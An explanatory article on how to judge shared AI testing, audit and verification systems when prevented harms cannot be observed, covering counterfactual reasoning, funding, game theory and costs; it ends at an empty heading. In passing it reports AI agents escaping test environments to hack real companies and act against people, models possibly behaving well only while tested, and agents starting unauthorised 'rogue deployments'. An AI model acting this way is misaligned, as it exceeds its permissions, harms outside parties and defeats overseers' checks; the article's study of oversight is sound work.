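# Judging shared AI testing, audit and verification systems when the harms they prevent cannot be observed

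## What is shared AI testing infrastructure, and why can its benefits not be observed?

Shared AI testing infrastructure consists of the tests, staff, secure facilities, standards and funds that outside bodies (assessors) use to check several companies that build AI systems (developers). Interest in it grew sharply in 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent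 evaluations.

The main benefit that supporters promise is the prevention of harm. Nobody can count harms that never happen, so it is hard to say whether a testing system is worth its cost.

### Evaluation, audit and verification

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, in which a researcher typically gives the system questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. An audit is an outside examination of whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard. Verification means checking that a specific claim or commitment is true, often between parties who do not trust each other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the example of checking a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. They use "evaluation" more loosely, to include analysis of companies as well as models, and they treat an audit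 as a combination of evaluation and verification, done with access to non-public information. The distinctions matter because a model can pass every evaluation while the company protects it poorly against theft, which only an examination of the company would reveal.

In one example of verification, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reviewed a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR also read material that Anthropic had not published. In its original review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still have been very low.

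### Who runs the shared bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the government's science and technology department, builds tests and runs them on models from different companies, often before release. Other governments have similar bodies or are building them. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists ten network members, including the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore, and offers common guidance for third-party evaluators.

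METR is a non-profit that assesses several AI developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust. Each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for the work, though developers give it free access to models.

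A California law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" from 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The governor has since ordered agencies to fast-track both laws, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that his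 expert panel wants the state to license auditors and revoke licences where necessary.

Assessors have also written rules for themselves. Several have adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Under this standard, an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed under AEF-1 that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release.

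### From a test to an avoided harm

A test can prevent harm only through a chain of events:

1. The test finds a flaw or a dangerous capability.
2. The developer learns of it.
3. A decision changes. The developer repairs the model, restricts who may use it, or delays the release.
4. Exposure falls, because fewer people can reach the dangerous behaviour or fewer people stand in its way.
5. Somebody who would have suffered harm does not.

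AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, shows which steps leave a record. It is a simulated company network that AISI staff spent five months building. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model, running without the public version's safeguards, broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These results document step 1 in detail, and OpenAI knows them, which covers step 2. The evidence for step 3 is OpenAI's own statement, reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the released model had tighter safeguards against higher-risk cyber requests, and that wider access required an extra security review. Step 4 is less clear. OpenAI could in principle count the requests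 its model refused and the customers it turned away, but no log records a break-in that a criminal would have carried out with an unguarded model and did not.

Step 3 is already difficult to confirm, because OpenAI's statement does not establish that AISI's result caused the safeguards. The company might have added them after its own tests. The shared system's additional effect is the part of a result that developers' own testing would not have produced, and only that part counts in its favour. Brundage and colleagues have somewhat better evidence. They report that testing by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release. This covers the first three steps but does not show how much harm those issues would have done.

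Some records from the early steps exist but stay private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A legislature could, at least in principle, require disclosure of such evidence, but it could not require disclosure of a harm that did not occur. People can still use records from the early steps as proxy measures, which are observable substitutes for avoided harm.

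### The half of the subtraction that nobody sees

Avoided harm is a difference between two quantities:

avoided harm = H(without) − H(with)

H(with) is the harm that occurs while the infrastructure exists. H(without) is the harm that would have occurred over the same period if the infrastructure had not existed, a situation called the counterfactual. Both must use the same unit, such as deaths or money. Only H(with) can be observed, because the counterfactual never happens. Developers test their own models, so the counterfactual includes those internal tests but no shared ones. Comparing the infrastructure with no testing at all would overstate its benefit.

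Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, because half of the patients treatment 1 doesn't cure recover anyway. But treatment 1 kills no one, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, 10% of the total. Survival statistics alone cannot distinguish the treatments, so doing so requires a causal model of how each one works.

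The doctors in this example still know much more than anyone judging AI testing. They know that half of untreated patients die, so they can calculate that either treatment raises survival by 30 percentage points on average. Nobody can calculate even the average effect of AI testing, because nobody knows how much harm would occur without it.

The difference can also be negative. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the aftermath of a cyber evaluation in which agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work. Any damage the agents did counts toward H(with) and would not have happened without the test.

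### Why the missing figure is hard to estimate

Researchers often estimate quantities they cannot observe. Medical trials, for example, use a control group to estimate what would have happened without treatment. But four features of AI testing block the usual methods for estimating H(without).

The worst harms are rare. Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability p every year and that the years are independent. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^10. Ten quiet years rule out, at 95% confidence, only those values of p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^10 equal to 0.05 gives

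p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A decade without a catastrophe rules out only annual probabilities above about 26%. An annual risk of 10%, which few people would accept, would still produce a catastrophe-free decade about 35% of the time. Ruling out everything above 1% a year would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe. Counting each developer separately doesn't help. Five developers over ten years give 50 catastrophe-free developer-years, which lowers the bound to about 6% a year for each developer, but five independent risks of that size combine into the same 26% for the industry. These figures all concern the risk with testing in place, so they don't provide an estimate of H(without). More common harms are easier to study because data on everyday failures should accumulate faster. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine faulty outputs and self-harm as well as cyberattacks.

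A comparison group of unchecked developers would make the benefits of a shared system much easier to observe. But a fully successful system would include every developer, leaving no such group. Brundage and colleagues argue for wide participation, partly because developers who skip the checks could otherwise gain an advantage over those who undergo them. Participation is still incomplete. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed AISI with a new model for the first time. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

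These models make a poor control group. Officials and companies chose them for their own reasons, so they may differ from other models in how dangerous they are. They are also not entirely untested. US officials wanted to review the second batch themselves, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes Opus 5.5 in its list of assessments. Their developers had also worked with AISI on earlier models and could apply what they had learned. Researchers in other fields have assigned inspections at random, but that works best with many firms, and few companies build the most capable AI.

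The deterrent effect of testing is hard to measure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier, but they do not measure this effect. Suppose a developer repairs a flaw because an assessor is coming. The assessor finds nothing and writes a clean report. The report would be the same if the assessor had overlooked the flaw. It would also be the same if the model had detected the test and behaved well until it was over, a worry that evaluators raised with NPR. A fall in the number of flaws found could therefore mean that developers are fixing more flaws before review or that tests are missing more of them.

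AI systems also change between tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Zero Energy became outdated almost as quickly. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR estimated that models at Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

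Such rapid change makes simple before-and-after comparisons unreliable. If incidents doubled in the years after a country opened a testing institute, the cause might be more capable models, and incidents might have tripled without the institute. If incidents halved, the cause might be safeguards that developers improved without outside help.

### The preparedness paradox and its opposite

The preparedness paradox is that preventing a disaster can make the danger look exaggerated, because little damage occurs. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired computer systems that stored years as two digits and might have misread the new date. Little went wrong, and some people later called the repairs an overreaction. They mistakenly used H(with) as an estimate of H(without). Subtracting one from the other then gives a benefit of zero, however much harm the repairs prevented. A testing system that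 prevented a catastrophe could lose its budget through the same error.

Older forms of oversight have some protection against this mistake. As Brundage and colleagues point out, independent scrutiny of other technologies often began only after major disasters, so the public had already seen what could happen without it. Supporters of AI testing want checks in place before the worst harms occur, so if they succeed, they will have no disaster to cite as evidence.

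The opposite mistake is to credit a useless system with every quiet year. Its defenders take the worst forecast as H(without), observe that H(with) is small, and claim the whole difference. But quiet years are weak evidence. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is 2% if the testing is worthless and 1% if it works. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is then about 82% if the testing is worthless and about 90% if it works. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the testing works should be about 53% confident after a quiet decade. If there had been a catastrophe, their confidence should fall to about 34%, which is a larger shift but doesn't rule out that the testing halved the risk.

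## What does sharing add, and what does it put at risk?

Whether to test AI systems and whether to share the tests are separate questions, and people can observe some of the benefits and drawbacks of sharing. In principle, each developer could build and run its own tests that are as thorough as shared ones. If both approaches found the same flaws, they would prevent the same harm, and the choice between them would depend on other factors, starting with cost.

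### Economies of scale

Take an invented example. Three developers each need a core facility, with secure computers, simulated networks and specialist staff, that costs 12. Each also needs tests specific to its own models, which cost 2. The units could be millions of dollars. The totals are

separate provision: 3 × (12 + 2) = 42

shared provision: 12 + (3 × 2) = 18

Sharing saves 24, the cost of the two facilities that nobody has to build. With n developers and a core facility costing F, the saving is (n − 1) × F, which can be calculated without estimating the harm avoided.

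Sharing saves money only if the developers would have tested anyway. If none of them would have, the shared system adds 18 of new spending. If just one would have built a full facility, it would have spent 14, so sharing costs 4 more and brings two extra developers into testing. If all three would have used a cheap facility costing 3, they would have spent 15 between them, so sharing costs 3 more. Supporters must then show that the extra testing is worth the extra money, which again requires estimating the harm avoided.

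Some real tests have this cost structure. AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, took far more effort to build than it takes to run. But a shared facility has costs that a private one avoids. It has to protect each developer's secrets from the others. If three developers finish models in the same month, either two of them wait or somebody pays for spare capacity. In the example, these extra costs could reach 24 before separate facilities became cheaper.

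### Comparable results, lessons and independence

Two developers that write their own hacking tests can both report a pass, but the two results may not mean the same thing. A common test makes results comparable, especially if its questions stay secret, because a model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability being tested. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for testing models on hidden data in a secure testbed (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, which is quite different from testing for dangerous capabilities.

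Private arrangements make comparison harder. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

An assessor that works with several developers can pass lessons from one to the others. After its agents acted against real people during a test, the AI Security Institute published an account of its new precautions, hoping to help others who do similar work. It had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed their design.

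According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. The agencies ask organisations to report these incidents and near misses to two federal bodies. Each developer sees only its own near misses, so pooling them could reveal patterns that no single developer would notice. But a developer that reports a near miss risks embarrassment while its competitors learn from the report, and voluntary practices do not remove that disincentive.

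Sharing can also make assessors more independent. An assessor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, while an assessor with a single client loses all of it. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records a concern that auditors can become captured by the companies that hire them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud.

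The Enron case also shows that having many clients does not guarantee that an auditor will be strict. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and had many other clients, yet it still did not want to upset a valuable one. Having several clients also offers no protection if all of them prefer an easy examination.

### Why developers underfund a common good

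Developers may not arrange sharing themselves, even if it saves money, because much of the benefit goes to companies that don't pay. Publishing a better test helps every developer, and a good safety record can earn public trust for the whole industry. Economists call such benefits public goods, because one person's use leaves no less for others and people who don't contribute can't easily be excluded.

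Suppose the core facility still costs 12 and is worth 6 to each of the three developers, whoever pays for it. The total benefit is 18, so the group gains by building it. No developer will build it alone, because it would spend 12 to gain 6. If all three split the cost equally, each pays 4 and gains 2 overall. But if one refuses to pay and the other two build it anyway, the one that refused gains 6. The other two each pay 6 for a benefit of 6, so they have no reason to continue.

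In this case the saving of 24 was never available either, because a developer that values a facility at 6 would not have bought its own for 12. The developers don't count the public's benefit, so each would still do best to let somebody else pay, even if the facility prevented harm worth 100 to people outside the industry.

Complaints about funding fit this account. Commenters to NTIA said that inadequate funding, limited access to data and computing power, and a shortage of qualified staff make it harder to evaluate AI systems. Koivula and Tlaie argue that donations have helped fill the funding gap but are unpredictable and too small. Both sources favour more funding, so neither is neutral, but METR's reliance on donations is consistent with what they describe.

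### Assurance between rivals

Developers also compete, so one that delays a risky model may fall behind one that doesn't. A simple game shows how shared verification could help. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

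If A expects B to hold back, A does better by holding back too, since 4 is more than 3. If A expects B to race, A does better by racing, since 2 is more than 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Both developers prefer to hold back together, but neither wants to do it alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. A expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Holding back pays better when

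4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3

A developer will race if it is only 60% confident that its rival will hold back, even when the rival is willing to hold back and has the same doubts.

Verification can raise that confidence. Suppose A is 50% confident that B is holding back, and an assessor then checks B. The assessor clears 90% of developers that are holding back and mistakenly clears 20% of those that are racing. A clean report raises A's confidence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, so A holds back. If the assessor cleared 60% of racing developers instead, a clean report would raise A's confidence only to 60%, and A would race. B needs the same assurance about A, so both developers must trust the checks. That is easier when they share an assessor than when each hires its own.

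This result depends heavily on the payoffs. If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Proof that B was holding back would give A no reason to do the same, and verification would help only if somebody also penalised developers for racing.

People in industry and government disagree about the real payoffs. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for an industry-wide slowdown and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has endorsed the idea. Their position makes sense if developers are in something like an assurance game. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins!" If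 the prize for getting ahead is that large, the prisoner's dilemma is the better description.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) presents a more detailed model of competing AI companies in which both possibilities can occur. Every company prefers to be safe when the risk of disaster is high enough, and to take risks when it is low enough. In between, it can be stable for all companies to be safe or for all to take risks. Companies that learn by copying successful rivals then tend towards the option that does better when half the field chooses each. In the table above, that option is racing, which earns an average of 2.5 against such a field, compared with 2 for holding back.

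### When one error affects every developer

Duplicate tests cost money, but each can catch flaws that another misses. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous flaws and their errors are independent. A developer that uses both will miss 4% of those flaws (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20% if it relies on one shared test.

Sharing also makes failures happen together. Suppose all three developers' models have the same flaw, and each test has a 20% chance of missing it. On average, 0.6 developers will miss it, whether they use three independent tests or a shared one. But the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%, with independent tests and 20% with a shared test. The difference matters most when a developer that finds a flaw would warn the others, because then only one developer needs to find it.

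Some of the money saved by sharing could pay to restore this protection. In the earlier example, two shared facilities, each testing all three developers, would cost 2 × 18 = 36. That is still less than the 42 for separate provision, and each developer would get two tests instead of one. The miss rate would fall to 4% only if the two tests' misses were independent. If 10% of all flaws were invisible to both tests, and the rest of each test's misses were independent, the pair would miss about 11%. Assessors who trained at the same companies and use the same methods may well miss the same flaws.

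In 2026, a failure common to two developers' tests caused harm during testing. Irregular, an Israeli company, tests the hacking abilities of models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Irregular replied that Anthropic had disclosed the same problem a week earlier.

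On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Google said a bug in the test environment had allowed internet access, TechRadar reported. It also said that Gemini stopped in all three cases. Google had not thought the incidents warranted public disclosure, because they caused the companies no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

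The other two developers gave similar explanations. Anthropic blamed Irregular, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. OpenAI described a misunderstanding with Irregular that left test systems connected to the internet, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). (OpenAI agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July had a different cause.) Irregular confirmed that the same issue led to all four companies' disclosures. Irregular may not have been solely at fault. A source cited in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards.

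Constantin argues that the shared cause should change how people interpret the incidents. If four companies had independently lost control of their models, that would be evidence about what the models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is mainly evidence about a supplier. This seems right about how the models got online, but the faulty environment doesn't explain what they did there. TechRadar contrasts Gemini, which stopped once it determined it was outside the test, with the models in other developers' incidents.

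Four developers were exposed to the same error because they had all hired the same specialist, Irregular, even though nobody had set it up as a shared public system. A market of private assessors therefore offers little protection against common failure if most developers choose the same one. But Irregular could also warn every affected developer in late July and repair the problem for all of them. The public found out much more slowly, through separate announcements spread over seven weeks.

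*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, recommends that buyers ask whether an assessor could tell them, months later, which of its tests ran on a faulty setup. This is laborious without good records. Anthropic, for example, reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find three incidents. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing standards, containment and disclosure. Federal standards could make every assessor more careful, but an error in them would affect every assessor too.

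A shared assessor can also fail by stopping work. AISI reported its own incident in August and could not resume most evaluations until around the start of October. While AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations were on hold, no developer could get them. A second assessor able to run similar tests would have reduced the disruption.

### Who pays, and who chooses the assessor

A shared system needs someone to collect the money and choose the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support it. A developer could no longer choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one. Researchers have tried central assignment with pollution auditors in the Indian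 state of Gujarat.

The opt-in fee is the weak point of this design. Developers have the same reason to avoid it as they had to avoid paying for the core facility, and those with something to hide have an extra one. Brundage and colleagues suggest changing the incentive by writing audit requirements into government purchasing. A developer that refused an audit would then lose sales.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies in July 2025. They compare this with the average audit fees of large listed companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period to avoid becoming too attached to one.

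Under this plan, contributions would rise automatically as companies invested more. No single developer could punish an assessor by taking its business elsewhere, though developers could still pressure assessors collectively by threatening to leave the fund. Koivula and Tlaie expect the first money to come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and their plan does not compel anyone to contribute. Eventually, they want insurers to offer discounts to companies that undergo credible assessments, backed by laws that make developers liable for harm.

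Even a well-funded system might pay for bad audits. Brundage et al. recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of firms that do poor work. But such a body would need a way to recognise poor work. Bova et al. study how a government should pay auditors when it cannot tell good ones from bad.

In their main example, a high-quality auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies, and a low-quality auditor catches none. High quality is expensive, so a high-quality auditor loses 1, while a low-quality auditor breaks even. Companies can see their auditor's quality before they decide how safe to be. Suppose they behave safely under a high-quality auditor and unsafely under a low-quality one, and the government sets each payment at 1.2. The auditors' profits are then as follows.

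| Payment scheme | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subsidy for every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Subsidy that the government takes back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

The flat subsidy raises every auditor's profit equally, so low quality still pays better. Under the bounty, the government pays auditors only for catching unsafe behaviour, so a high-quality auditor that deters it never collects. Auditors learn not to invest in quality, and companies go back to taking risks. Only the subsidy with a clawback rewards deterrence, provided the payment is greater than 1, the extra cost of high quality.

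Bova et al. then simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that imitate their more successful peers. With the clawback, many, but not all, auditors become high-quality in the situations where society would benefit from safer behaviour. The benefit is weaker with only about 10 AI companies, which matters because few companies build the most capable AI. Auditing can also do more harm than good by slowing useful work when the risk of disaster is low and safety precautions cause long delays. A government regulator with the same detection rate reduces risk more than private auditors do, but it also slows companies much more in those low-risk cases.

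The clawback works only if the government discovers the failures that auditors miss, and Bova et al. assume that it always does. If it discovered one in ten, a low-quality auditor would keep its payment 90% of the time. The payment would then have to be greater than 10, instead of 1, for high-quality auditing to be more profitable. If catastrophes are rare, years could pass without a failure to discover, and low-quality auditors would keep their payments. The government could avoid this wait by planting known flaws and checking which auditors find them.

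## What does being checked cost, and who bears it?

The costs of a testing system are easier to count than the harm it prevents, because somebody usually pays a bill, does extra work or waits. But adding up the bills doesn't give the cost to society. Suppose a developer pays an assessor $5 million for an audit, and the assessor spends $4 million on staff and computing and keeps $1 million as profit. The audit costs the developer $5 million, but it costs society only the $4 million of staff time and computing. The other $1 million is a transfer from the developer to the assessor. If a donor or a government paid instead, the cost to society would still be $4 million.

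Most of the burdens of being checked mix the two.

| Burden | Cost to society | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and computing | Work and chip time that could have gone elsewhere | Profit in the assessor's fee or in the price of computing |
| Staff time | Work that the developer's staff put off | Little or none |
| Delayed release | Customers wait for a better model | Sales that go to a rival |
| Exposure of trade secrets | Less reason to invest in research | Commercial advantage that passes to a rival |
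| New security risk | Damage that thieves do, and spending on protection | Money or computing that thieves take |
| Limits on what staff may say | Warnings that never reach the public | Little or none |

### Fees, computing and staff time

One in-depth investigation gives an idea of the cost. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both non-profits, examined the attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR reportedly used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of AI models) in that time, and reportedly estimates that a two-month version would cost more than $10 million. Both figures are second-hand, so they are rough guides at best.

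At the reported rate of about $67,000 a day, 60 days would cost $4 million. A price above $10 million therefore implies a longer and deeper investigation, with more staff or computing per day.

The researchers had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which presumably used most of the credits. Delegating also made the work less reliable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. People would have done the analysis better but taken far longer.

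OpenAI's own investigation was much larger. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had scanned more than 7 billion logs, at an estimated computing cost of $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips. OpenAI would have had to investigate the attack anyway, so this isn't a cost of outside checking. If the second-hand figure is right, METR's credits came to between 3% and 10% of OpenAI's estimated computing cost.

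The real gap was probably wider. Fortune puts OpenAI's margin on API sales at 70%. If the credits came from OpenAI, computing with a list price of $400,000 would have cost the company about $120,000 to supply, unless METR's work displaced work for a paying customer.

Staff time varies even more. METR's *Updates* page describes a test in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. A similar test at OpenAI took two people three weeks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a much bigger project, in which the non-profit Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months.

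If all six work full time, that is about 510 working days. If each of those days took two hours of an OpenAI employee's time, the total would be about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. A large company can easily afford the salary, but it may find it harder to spare the time of the few people who can answer the assessors' questions.

### Who pays the assessors

METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens (the units in which companies meter model use). A developer that supplies free tokens pays part of the cost in kind, and donors pay most of the rest.

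Those donations have grown. In October 2024 the research organisation RAND (2024) announced that it and METR would share about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that works through the conference organisation TED. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Seven investigations at $10 million each would use almost all of that $71 million.

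Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had also struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised. When qualified people are scarce, auditing one developer may leave another unchecked, and auditors' salaries don't include that loss to society.

Anthropic, by contrast, will directly fund the work of its first embedded assessor, the consulting company Accenture. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits, which would use their own money.

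When a developer pays its assessor directly, the company that creates the risk bears the cost, but the assessor has a reason to please its client. Accenture has a further reason to please Anthropic, because the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Donations avoid this conflict, but then charities pay to check some of the richest companies in the world.

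### Delayed release

Delay could cost a large developer far more than an audit fee. Suppose a new model would raise a company's sales by $5 billion a year. If the company waited the four weeks that the AEF-1 standard often requires and never recovered the lost sales, it would lose

$5 billion × 4/52 ≈ $385 million

That is 77 times the price of a $5 million audit. But if customers spent 80% of that money on a rival's model, about $308 million would be a transfer to the rival. The remaining $77 million of sales would disappear, and the cost to society would be what those sales were worth to customers minus the cost of running the model.

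The company can also shorten the delay by running the outside evaluation alongside its own final tests. If those tests take 15 business days, and the assessor starts the same day and takes 20, the evaluation delays the release by only five days, and the lost sales fall to about $96 million.

Developers can also avoid delay by giving assessors less time, as OpenAI did with SecureBio. The public then bears the burden, because it gets weaker evidence. OpenAI's embedded assessments put less pressure on release dates, because the first ones focus on models during training and internal use.

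### Trade secrets

Assessors sometimes need to see information that would help a competitor. When Anthropic redacted METR's study of its research, it described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the study's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

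This arrangement protected Anthropic, but readers paid for it, because they had to rely more on METR's judgement.

If a secret leaked, a rival would gain most of what the developer lost, and customers might even benefit from stronger competition. But developers would have less reason to invest in research if rivals could copy the results, and a leaked training method could speed up the race that many supporters of testing want to slow. Even someone who cares only about safety therefore has reason to protect some secrets. It is a problem, though, if the developer alone decides what counts as a secret.

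### New security risk

Every assessor that holds a developer's data or passwords gives thieves another place to look. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August.

In March, attackers broke into a server that a METR researcher was using to run AI agents. The researcher had built the software with AI help, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login requirement. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key (the password that gives access to a company's models) and received it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, more than METR reportedly spent on the Hugging Face investigation.

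METR failed to notice partly because its normal work uses so much computing. The credits were also free, so there was no bill to alert METR and no spending limit on the key. The developer that donated the credits bore most of the loss.

In May, other attackers probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick staff into revealing their own. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. During the same period, METR accidentally left one of its databases open to outside queries. The database contained some sensitive data about AI models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had briefly tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached any private data.

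METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. This is its own account, though an outside security consultant worked on the investigation. The incidents still led METR to shut down nearly all its public services for a time, cut off its staff's access to sensitive data, hire a head of security and rebuild parts of its systems.

The risk of a serious leak grows with the number of assessors. If five assessors each have an independent 1% chance of a serious leak each year, the annual chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A single shared assessor would keep the chance at 1%, but one leak could then expose several developers.

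*Capability evaluations are not on track*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, warns that outside evaluators already struggle to get access and that stricter security requirements will make this harder. A small non-profit must spend about as much as a large consulting firm on some protections, so strict requirements could favour big assessors. Big assessors are more likely to have other business with the developers they check, as Accenture's case illustrates.

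### OpenAI's access terms

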